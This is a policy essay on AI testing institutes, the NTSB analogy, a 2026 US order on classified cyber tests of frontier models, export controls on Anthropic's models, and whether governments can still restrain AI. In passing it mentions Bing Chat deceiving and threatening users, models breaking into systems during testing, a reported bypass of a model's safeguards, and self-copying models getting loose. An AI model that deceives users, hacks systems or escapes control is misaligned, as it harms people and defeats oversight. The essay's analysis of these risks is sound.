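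However, the result supports only the rating of what the models can do. The institute tested them with the safeguards off, so it could not show how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures come only from OpenAI's own tests. The British report also came about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late to affect public debate about the release, though the company may have seen private results earlier.

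The institute's conclusion also agreed with the company's, so it is weak evidence of independence. Stronger evidence would be a published finding that a company had rated its model too low, especially if the company had supplied the model voluntarily and could refuse to supply the next one.

### A network of institutes

Other countries copied the model. In November 2024 the British and American institutes met their counterparts in San Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members have run joint exercises in which several teams test the same model, for example in different languages, to see whether their results are comparable. If the results aren't comparable, a government can't safely rely on another country's tests.

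In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing "safety" from its title too. Britain became its coordinator.

The EU's member of the network is the AI Office, which is a regulator. A company that lets Britain test an unreleased model might reasonably wonder whether European officials will hear about the results. The network has mostly exchanged methods rather than companies' confidential data, which reduces the risk. But a regulation skeptic still has reason for concern, because a body with no power to regulate can pass evidence to one that has it. The AI Office's membership also puts the American centre in an awkward position, since the centre's 2025 mandate includes resisting the kind of foreign regulation that the AI Office exists to enforce.

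### What a testing body gains by not regulating

The best argument for keeping a testing body non-regulatory is that companies are more open with it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with another weakness to control the computer systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company that expected a fine for every flaw would have reason to show testers as little as possible.

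Avoiding regulation also made the institutes quick to set up. Britain launched its institute about four months after it began building its first team, and the American and British institutes published joint tests of unreleased models before the end of 2024. The EU had to pass a law and then wait for its enforcement powers to take effect. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the EU was also writing rules, but anyone who expects advanced AI soon should count the years of delay as a drawback.

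The institutes also survived changes of government, Britain's from the Conservatives to Labour in 2024 and America's from Biden to Trump, who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy. Their lack of power probably helped, since the compulsory reporting rule did not survive the change from Biden to Trump. But the American institute was also cheap and useful in competition with China, so it is hard to say how much its voluntary character mattered. Industry support also helped. Just before the officials silenced CAISI, OpenAI called for strengthening it, perhaps partly because a federal testing body that can't block a release suits a large developer better than the alternatives.

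That arrangement lets companies refuse. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the British institute access to models before release, despite the commitments they had made at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety the previous November. In 2025, TIME reported that Google had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Meta is not among the five companies with American agreements. The institutes don't need permission to test models that the public can download, which helps explain why CAISI could examine DeepSeek so freely. A voluntary system can therefore leave the most secretive developers almost untested.

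The institute also depends on ministers, because no British law requires it to exist. In November 2024 Kyle said the government planned to make the testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. The British institute's better record so far comes more from ministers' choices and its larger budget than from any legal protection. A future government could silence it as easily as the Trump administration silenced CAISI.

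### An older example: the NTSB

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Watney suggests as a model for investigating AI accidents, has operated for over half a century without becoming a regulator. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, then made it independent in a 1974 law so that investigators would be separate from any agency whose decisions they might have to criticise. The board investigates accidents, identifies the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules, fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

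The National Transportation Safety Board can do this job because the law gives it powers that the AI institutes lack. Its investigators can enter an accident site, inspect equipment and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. The board must publish its accident reports, and the Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company has less reason to hide what went wrong.

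| | NTSB | British AI institute | American AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can restrict a product | No | No | No |
| Can compel evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Exists by statute | Yes | No | No |
| Must publish its findings | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator that can act on them | Federal Aviation Administration and others | None for frontier models in general | None for frontier models in general |

The board also never needed to become a regulator, because the Federal Aviation Administration already was one. This may be the biggest difference from AI. If a testing body finds a serious danger and no other agency can act on it, people will press the testing body to act. For cars, one agency does both jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards.

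Advice from a body with no power to enforce it can take decades to have an effect. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board called for technology that would stop a train automatically when its crew failed to. Congress required such a system only in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020, more than 50 years after Darien. The board's overall record is better. It says recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations, but that figure would do little to reassure someone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

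Legal independence also has limits. In May 2025 President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The remaining members kept investigating and publishing, which a body not established by statute might not have been able to do.

The comparison with the NTSB has limits, since most of the board's work starts after an accident. An AI institute usually has to judge a model before anything has gone wrong, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence. That makes a power to compel evidence more important for AI than for aviation, but also more intrusive. On the narrow definition, compulsory access is regulation. But a regulation skeptic who accepts the NTSB has already accepted investigators who can demand evidence but can't take a product off the market.

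The House committee's bill would establish the American centre in law, but that alone would not have kept its reports public in June 2026. The NTSB's reports stay public because the law also requires the board to release them.

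## Does readiness turn into regulation by stealth?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up government tests of advanced AI and ruled out requiring a licence to release it. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Access began to return on 1 July. Regulation skeptics had warned that voluntary testing would lead to something like this, and by the end of the year they had more examples to cite.

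### How the argument works

Regulation skeptics can grant that officials who build readiness mean to stop there, and still argue that ordinary pressures will lead them to regulate.

A voluntary standard can become compulsory without a new law. Suppose most leading companies let the government test their models and one refuses. If that company's model then causes harm, a court may ask why it skipped a precaution its rivals took. An insurer may charge the company more, and large customers may buy elsewhere. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), advising clients on the June order, warned that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", meaning the level of caution that courts expect.

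Reporting rules also need a threshold for which models officials consider risky enough to report. Once that threshold exists, officials can restrict those models with a short amendment. Kristian Stout made a related point about classified tests in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He liked the order's refusal to require licences, but thought a review based on secret benchmarks and federal decisions could "grow teeth later".

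Officials who gain new powers look for ways to use them. The free-market James Madison Institute imagines a government that starts by asking whether a model refuses to help build cyberweapons and, a few administrations later, asks why the model disagrees with federal policy. Officials also have an incentive to be strict, because the public will blame them for letting a dangerous model through but will seldom hear about a harmless one they delayed.

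Early access also gives officials informal leverage, because a company that depends on the government for contracts and export licences may treat a request as an order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), and thinks it can be worse than open licensing. An open licensing agency such as the Food and Drug Administration at least has to decide on technical grounds, under a law that Congress wrote, and companies can challenge its decisions.

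The skeptic's argument holds if even one of these pressures is strong. Bullock concedes much of the point. He writes that readiness might look to a libertarian like giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies won't "start hallucinating nails", and he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

### The June order and its secret tests

The industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing nearly stopped the order. In May, on the morning of the planned signing, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president and reportedly passed on that fear (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about transparency together in 2024, both thought the draft's review process was probably worse than nothing.

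Trump signed a milder version 12 days later, as Executive Order 14409. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with readiness in the plainest sense. These parts direct federal agencies, not AI companies, to strengthen their own computer systems, hire more cybersecurity specialists and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws.

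Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The May draft had allowed 90 days. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

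The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though early access could be very valuable to a business. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the NSA has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so the review could last longer than 30 days. He still thought the order might improve on the informal arrangements before it.

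According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House met its August deadline for the testing framework but has kept the framework secret, so companies outside the programme can't see how the government tests models or what result would cause concern.

### Do voluntary standards harden?

A voluntary standard can gain legal force over time. In 2014 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risks. In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and in 2018 Ohio gave companies that followed it, or a similar standard, a legal defence in lawsuits over data breaches. But Congress never required private companies in general to follow it.

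The 2026 testing framework is too new to have a similar record. Courts are also less likely to turn it into a binding standard, because a judge can't easily fault a company for ignoring standards it wasn't allowed to see. Pressure from buyers may come sooner. TechTarget suggested that taking part might become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a better candidate, because it is public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

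- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to each form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

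Lawmakers in California and New York dropped compulsory outside audits from their bills, but six companies have now promised audits voluntarily. Such a promise could gradually acquire legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead the public, and shareholders can sue if directors mislead them. If an accident happened at a company that had made no such promise, a court might ask why it had no auditor when the other six did.

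Courts can do this without a government standard, however. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges it lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, and no law required them to. Blocking voluntary standards would therefore not stop courts from expecting more of companies.

### Do reporting thresholds become control thresholds?

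The best evidence that readiness measures turn into regulation comes from before 2026. Four months after the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule, it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which unpublished model weights would need an export licence. This is almost exactly what skeptics predict. But the step was reversible, and in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the licence rule.

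In 2026 the US government restricted AI models before it had set a threshold for doing so. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, about seven weeks before the NSA's tests were due. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). So officials were using one company's product as their standard. Ball, who had called the order a licensing system in all but name, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence.

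The companies could have disputed a public threshold. The skeptics may still turn out to be right about the NSA's classified one, because a future president who wanted to license frontier models would already have a list of which ones to cover.

### Do agencies look for uses for new powers?

There are some signs that the government's role is widening. The order concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, but in August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The White House also has a standing AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, which adopted its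 charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, worries less than Ball does that the reviews will become licensing. But he would have based the testing at CAISI, because he thinks a civilian standards body is less prone to mission creep than an intelligence agency.

The strongest power that officials used in 2026 already existed. The Commerce Department has not published its letter to Anthropic, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under rules based on that act, the department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by private letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first time the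 government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

It is uncertain whether export law covers foreigners' use of Fable over the internet. These users never receive the model's weights, and the law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the law didn't already cover it.

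Officials had therefore found a new use for a power that Congress gave them eight years earlier. This supports the skeptics' general distrust of officials, but not their case against readiness, because Commerce could have sent the letter even if the government had never set up a testing body or signed the June order.

The warning that prompted the letter also came from outside government testing. Another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said officials had helped test the model and given assurances that it was safe.

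### Does access give officials leverage?

The skeptics' case is strongest here, because the government changed a product through private negotiation. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In June, officials tried and failed to get the company to pause its latest release, and Commerce then sent the letter, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Londoño, Fable came back with tighter safeguards and more often switched users to a weaker model.

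OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of approved partners because the White House had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. He added that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

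A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally correct, but OpenAI had held back a product at the government's request and released it after officials finished testing. Although CAISI still had no power to block a model, its tests had become part of a process that worked like approval.

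Londoño infers that companies that don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case doesn't quite show that, because Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI for testing before release and got into trouble for later refusing to withdraw a model. This is arguably worse for readiness, since cooperating on tests didn't protect the company. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a legal expert asked why any developer would want to collaborate after that. People worried about AI should take the question seriously, because much of what the government knows about AI comes from voluntary testing.

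So far OpenAI has kept cooperating. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. The review was voluntary, and Altman added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI may have cooperated out of goodwill or prudence, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

At least one delay came from a developer rather than the government. In August OpenAI slowed Astra's development under its own Preparedness Framework and told the administration about its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay may not have been wholly voluntary in law, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks.

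### Which steps are binding

| Step in 2026 | Legally binding on companies? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | No, and the order rules out a licence | Leading companies took part |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic, June | Yes, with penalties | Anthropic withdrew both models until July |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | No | OpenAI delayed the general release by about two weeks |
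| White House accord, September | No | Six companies signed |
| Accord deadlines, December and January | No | The same six companies agreed to them |

The GPT-5.6 request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The early access scheme is harder to classify. No leading developer is known to have refused it, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. The accord is more fully voluntary, because its terms are loose, the companies chose their own auditors, and officials have not threatened anyone over it.

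Officials have been inconsistent about turning preparedness measures into law. Some spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press, but the order then forbade one. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, yet the accord says it may eventually make sense to put its measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling the accord only "a start", and reports that Sacks presents it as companies accepting responsibility. Both men could sign up to the text because it left open whether its measures would become law.

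### What happened to older information bodies

Many US agencies collect information without becoming regulators. The Energy Information Administration, founded in 1977, is a good comparison because it has stronger powers than CAISI. Energy companies must answer many of its surveys and can be fined if they refuse. It publishes the results without needing approval from other officials, and after almost half a century it still sets no prices and grants no permits. NIST has worked on standards since 1901 without becoming a regulator either. But both agencies, like the NTSB, worked alongside regulators, and frontier AI has no regulator, so these examples are somewhat less reassuring than they seem.

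Some information-gathering bodies did become regulators. The Food and Drug Administration, which skeptics cite as a warning, began as a government chemistry laboratory. From 1902 its chief chemist fed preservatives to volunteers to test whether they were harmful, and in 1906 Congress gave the laboratory a food and drug law to enforce. The Bureau of Corporations, created in 1903 to investigate large companies and publish its findings, became part of the new Federal Trade Commission in 1915. In both cases the evidence these bodies had gathered helped persuade Congress to pass a law. Because Congress did so after a long public argument, a regulation skeptic can't fairly call the change stealth, though they may dislike it.

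Stout's own precedent is closer to the events of 2026. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government hold the keys. The NSA designed the technology, NIST published it as a voluntary standard, and export controls made it hard to sell strong alternatives abroad. Stout concludes that a security programme can protect established companies and slow innovation long before anyone admits it. That reading is reasonable, but hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years and relaxed most of the export controls in 2000.

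### Was 2026 stealth?

The administration was fairly open that it issued the order because Mythos had alarmed officials in April. People who want compulsory vetting also say so openly. The centrist think tank Third Way argues that a model that fails a government review should not reach the public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the order as a foundation for a mandatory scheme.

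AI incidents probably didn't cause the testing framework, but they seem to have shaped the accord. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) notes that the framework was ready days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. But the order had set that deadline in June, before either disclosure. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. By the time of the accord, Meta had disclosed a testing incident too.

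The methods were much less open than the reasons. The letter to Anthropic, the testing framework and the NSA's threshold are all secret. This secrecy has produced an unusual alliance of critics. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes nearly the same complaint as Londoño in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and both want Congress to set clear rules and limit what the president can do. Secret, improvised control seems to have led Londoño, a libertarian, to ask Congress for a law on frontier AI, which is a real change.

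Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that scrapping the order would not keep the government out of AI. They expected the government to get access through back channels and the White House to improvise under pressure once a serious threat appeared. Commerce's letter fits that prediction, although Trump had signed the order by then and its procedures weren't ready. An essay from the free-market American Enterprise Institute likewise argues that the shutdown looked arbitrary because there was no documented process, and doubts that the government had the expertise to judge frontier models.

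This evidence suggests that the risk of unwanted rules is real, but that it comes from waiting as well as from readiness. The worked example counted this risk against readiness, but part of it should also count against waiting.

Even Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, makes an exception for a "concrete, near-term threat", according to the summary in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. The dispute over Fable was about whether such a threat existed. Sacks described a cyberweapon, while Anthropic described a handful of minor flaws. According to Londoño, the government had only verbal evidence and no report from its own experts. Someone who holds Thierer's view would still need officials who can check whether such a threat exists.

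## Does readiness delay action until it is too late?

Regulation skeptics fear that officials will use their new powers too soon, while many people worried about AI fear that officials will still be collecting information when it is too late to act. The latter group argues that some losses from AI are permanent, that the evidence governments wait for arrives late and distorted, that institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, and that readiness lets politicians look active while they put off rules.

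Permanent losses, late evidence and slow institutions are reasons to want binding rules early, but not reasons to oppose readiness, because a government could hire experts and pass rules in the same year. Readiness does harm only if it replaces rules. The argument against readiness therefore depends most on the claim that it gives politicians an excuse to delay rules, which is the claim with the least evidence.

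### Losses that can't be undone

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to in the future. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He says restraint would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets people build strong models with less computing power. Rival countries would check each other's compliance.

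The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to control than use is. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the finished model can run it on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would also have no way to prove to a rival country that it had destroyed every copy, because training leaves copies on many machines.

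Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new ones | Developers learn to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on computing power | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need far less computing power | Developers train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | |
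| Dangerous models | A developer builds one; its weights get out; a model that can run and copy itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Training is already becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about ten and a half years at the slowest rate, or in less than three years at the fastest. These calculations ignore improvements in the chips themselves, and neither rate is sure to last, but the gap between the two results shows how uncertain the deadline is.

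Barnett's most important claim is that governments won't know when it is about to become too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

This is a good reason for caution, but it leaves open how early to act. If the point of no return is invisible, nobody can show that it still lies ahead. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, and some models may already be close to that threshold. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing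 about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range was 1.3 to three times as fast. Nobody has defined how much help counts as substantial, so it is unclear whether this much does.

The ratings are also one researcher's judgements, and they cover how hard a loss would be to undo, not how likely it is. Someone who would never want a worldwide halt might not regret losing the ability to impose one. Barnett answers that a government would need largely the same equipment to slow AI or steer it. He makes an exception for governments that would accept less certainty, such as those relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.

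Winter and Bullock could add that restraint does permanent harm too, since people could die of diseases that AI might have cured. They also expect authoritarian states to continue the research. Barnett agrees that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so his plan depends on mutual inspection. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, but admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept such checks on AI today.

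### Two ways of keeping options open

Barnett says that his recommendations would preserve governments' options at relatively small cost, and Winter and Bullock describe theirs in nearly the same way. Both sets of recommendations cover reporting and whistleblowers, but they differ in whom they affect.

| | Winter and Bullock's main measures | Barnett's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to do something | Government agencies and a few frontier developers | Also chip makers, cloud companies and buyers of AI chips |
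| Reporting | Safety tests and incidents | Capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of chips, all compulsory |
| Inspection | Government testing, with outside audits later | Possibly permanent inspectors on site, as at nuclear plants |
| Chips | None | Trackers that must confirm a chip's location before it will work; fewer direct sales to small buyers |
| Other countries | None | Export controls on chipmaking equipment; exchanges of information with China |

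Winter and Bullock want officials who know enough to choose well among many possible responses, while Barnett wants to keep one response, stopping, physically possible. A government could hire every expert on Winter and Bullock's list, conclude that it had to halt AI development, and still be unable to do so because it didn't know where the chips were.

Barnett's measures would not limit which models a company may build, but they would restrict ordinary commerce much more than a quarterly report does. He suggests, for example, that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. A university that wanted its own cluster would have to rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead, and the biggest companies would gain customers. These are "relatively small costs" compared with a halt, but they would also fall on many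 people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

A chip that works only after it has confirmed its location is a long step towards a chip that officials can switch off, and Barnett is open about this. Regulation skeptics who joined the alliance for readiness because it left the question of restriction open would have good reason to leave if the package came to include his measures.

His case is strongest for measures that get harder with time. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so a government can start a chip registry cheaply now. If it waits until chips have spread to thousands of small owners, it may never be able to finish one. By contrast, a government that hires experts two years late loses two years of their work but can still hire them.

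### Is the evidence biased?

Advocates of readiness would postpone most rules until officials know more. Critics reply that officials won't necessarily learn the truth by waiting, because the available evidence is skewed towards reassuring findings. Casper and colleagues make this case in detail, responding in part to opponents of California's SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Newsom said in his veto message that policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

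One source of bias is that AI companies decide what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Disclosure has improved since then but still has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears a race. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers can't check those conclusions.

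People with opposite forecasts disliked the redactions. Mowshowitz, who thinks time is running out, regretted them. Ramez Naam, a writer who thinks the leading AI forecasts are greatly exaggerated, called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double the pace of AI progress soon.

Some dangers are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot makes openly hostile statements about a group, but it is harder to detect subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with that group. This subtler prejudice can survive training against the open kind. Disasters without a precedent are harder still to study, because an unsafe system can have a clean record until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and those successes had led engineers to neglect warnings.

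Money can bias the evidence as well. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 essay by seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the essay didn't disclose them. Its writers later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. They should have told readers, but the omission doesn't show that the argument was wrong.

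In the historical cases, people argued for delay by demanding more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests and their allies made similar arguments about the climate in the 1980s and 1990s. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company play down the risks of smoking and later regretted it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

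These cases fit AI only in part. The tobacco companies were denying evidence that was already strong by 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Among AI risks, the comparison fits cyberattacks best, since testers have watched models take over networks and companies have admitted to break-ins. It fits human extinction much less well, because researchers are arguing about events that haven't happened.

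A list of ignored warnings also leaves out the warnings that proved excessive. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health imposed strict rules on genetic engineering before anyone had been hurt. It relaxed them over the next several years as experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The case gives some support to both sides, because the fears were largely mistaken but the agency was able to undo the rules. It could do so without an act of Congress because it had written the rules itself as conditions for research funding.

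Supporters of evidence-based policy can fairly reply that they don't propose to sit and wait. The 2024 essay asked for registration of models, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in any of these. Bommasani later became a lead writer of California's expert report, which quotes a warning about an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on little evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for more could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. Bommasani and colleagues respond that good policy can itself speed up the research that later policy needs. California's SB 53 then made some of that disclosure compulsory.

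The two groups are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues might accept waiting for better evidence before limiting developers, but not before requiring the disclosures that produce that evidence. Their argument supports readiness if readiness includes compulsory reporting. It counts heavily against relying on voluntary disclosure, which is roughly what the US federal government has done since it abandoned its reporting rule in 2025.

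### Are institutions slower than AI?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

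Winter and Bullock say that governments need years to build capacity. If they needed three years and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times, from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours. Officials hired at the start to supervise software that can do more than three days' work alone would by then be supervising software that can do nearly 14 years of full-time work alone.

The same sum applies to other things governments have done.

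| What governments did | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain went from its first small team to a testing institute | About 4 months | 1.1 | About 2 times |
| California's SB 53 went from its first Senate vote to taking effect | About 7 months | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| A three-year build-up of staff and equipment | 36 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |
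| The EU's AI Act went from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | About 63 months | 17.6 | About 200,000 times |

The last column shows what would happen if the present rate held throughout. AI improved more slowly than that while the EU was writing its law.

It isn't a forecast for the next three years either, partly because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks far more easily than on work where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who has long stressed this limit,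 was not surprised. A model whose horizon has grown a thousandfold on checkable software tasks might still be a poor judge of what to work on next.

There are also statistical doubts about the growth in AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Moving from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Growth therefore looks more impressive than it was during the years when models were moving through the first range. Above 30 minutes, where the best models now are, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding casts less doubt on recent growth.

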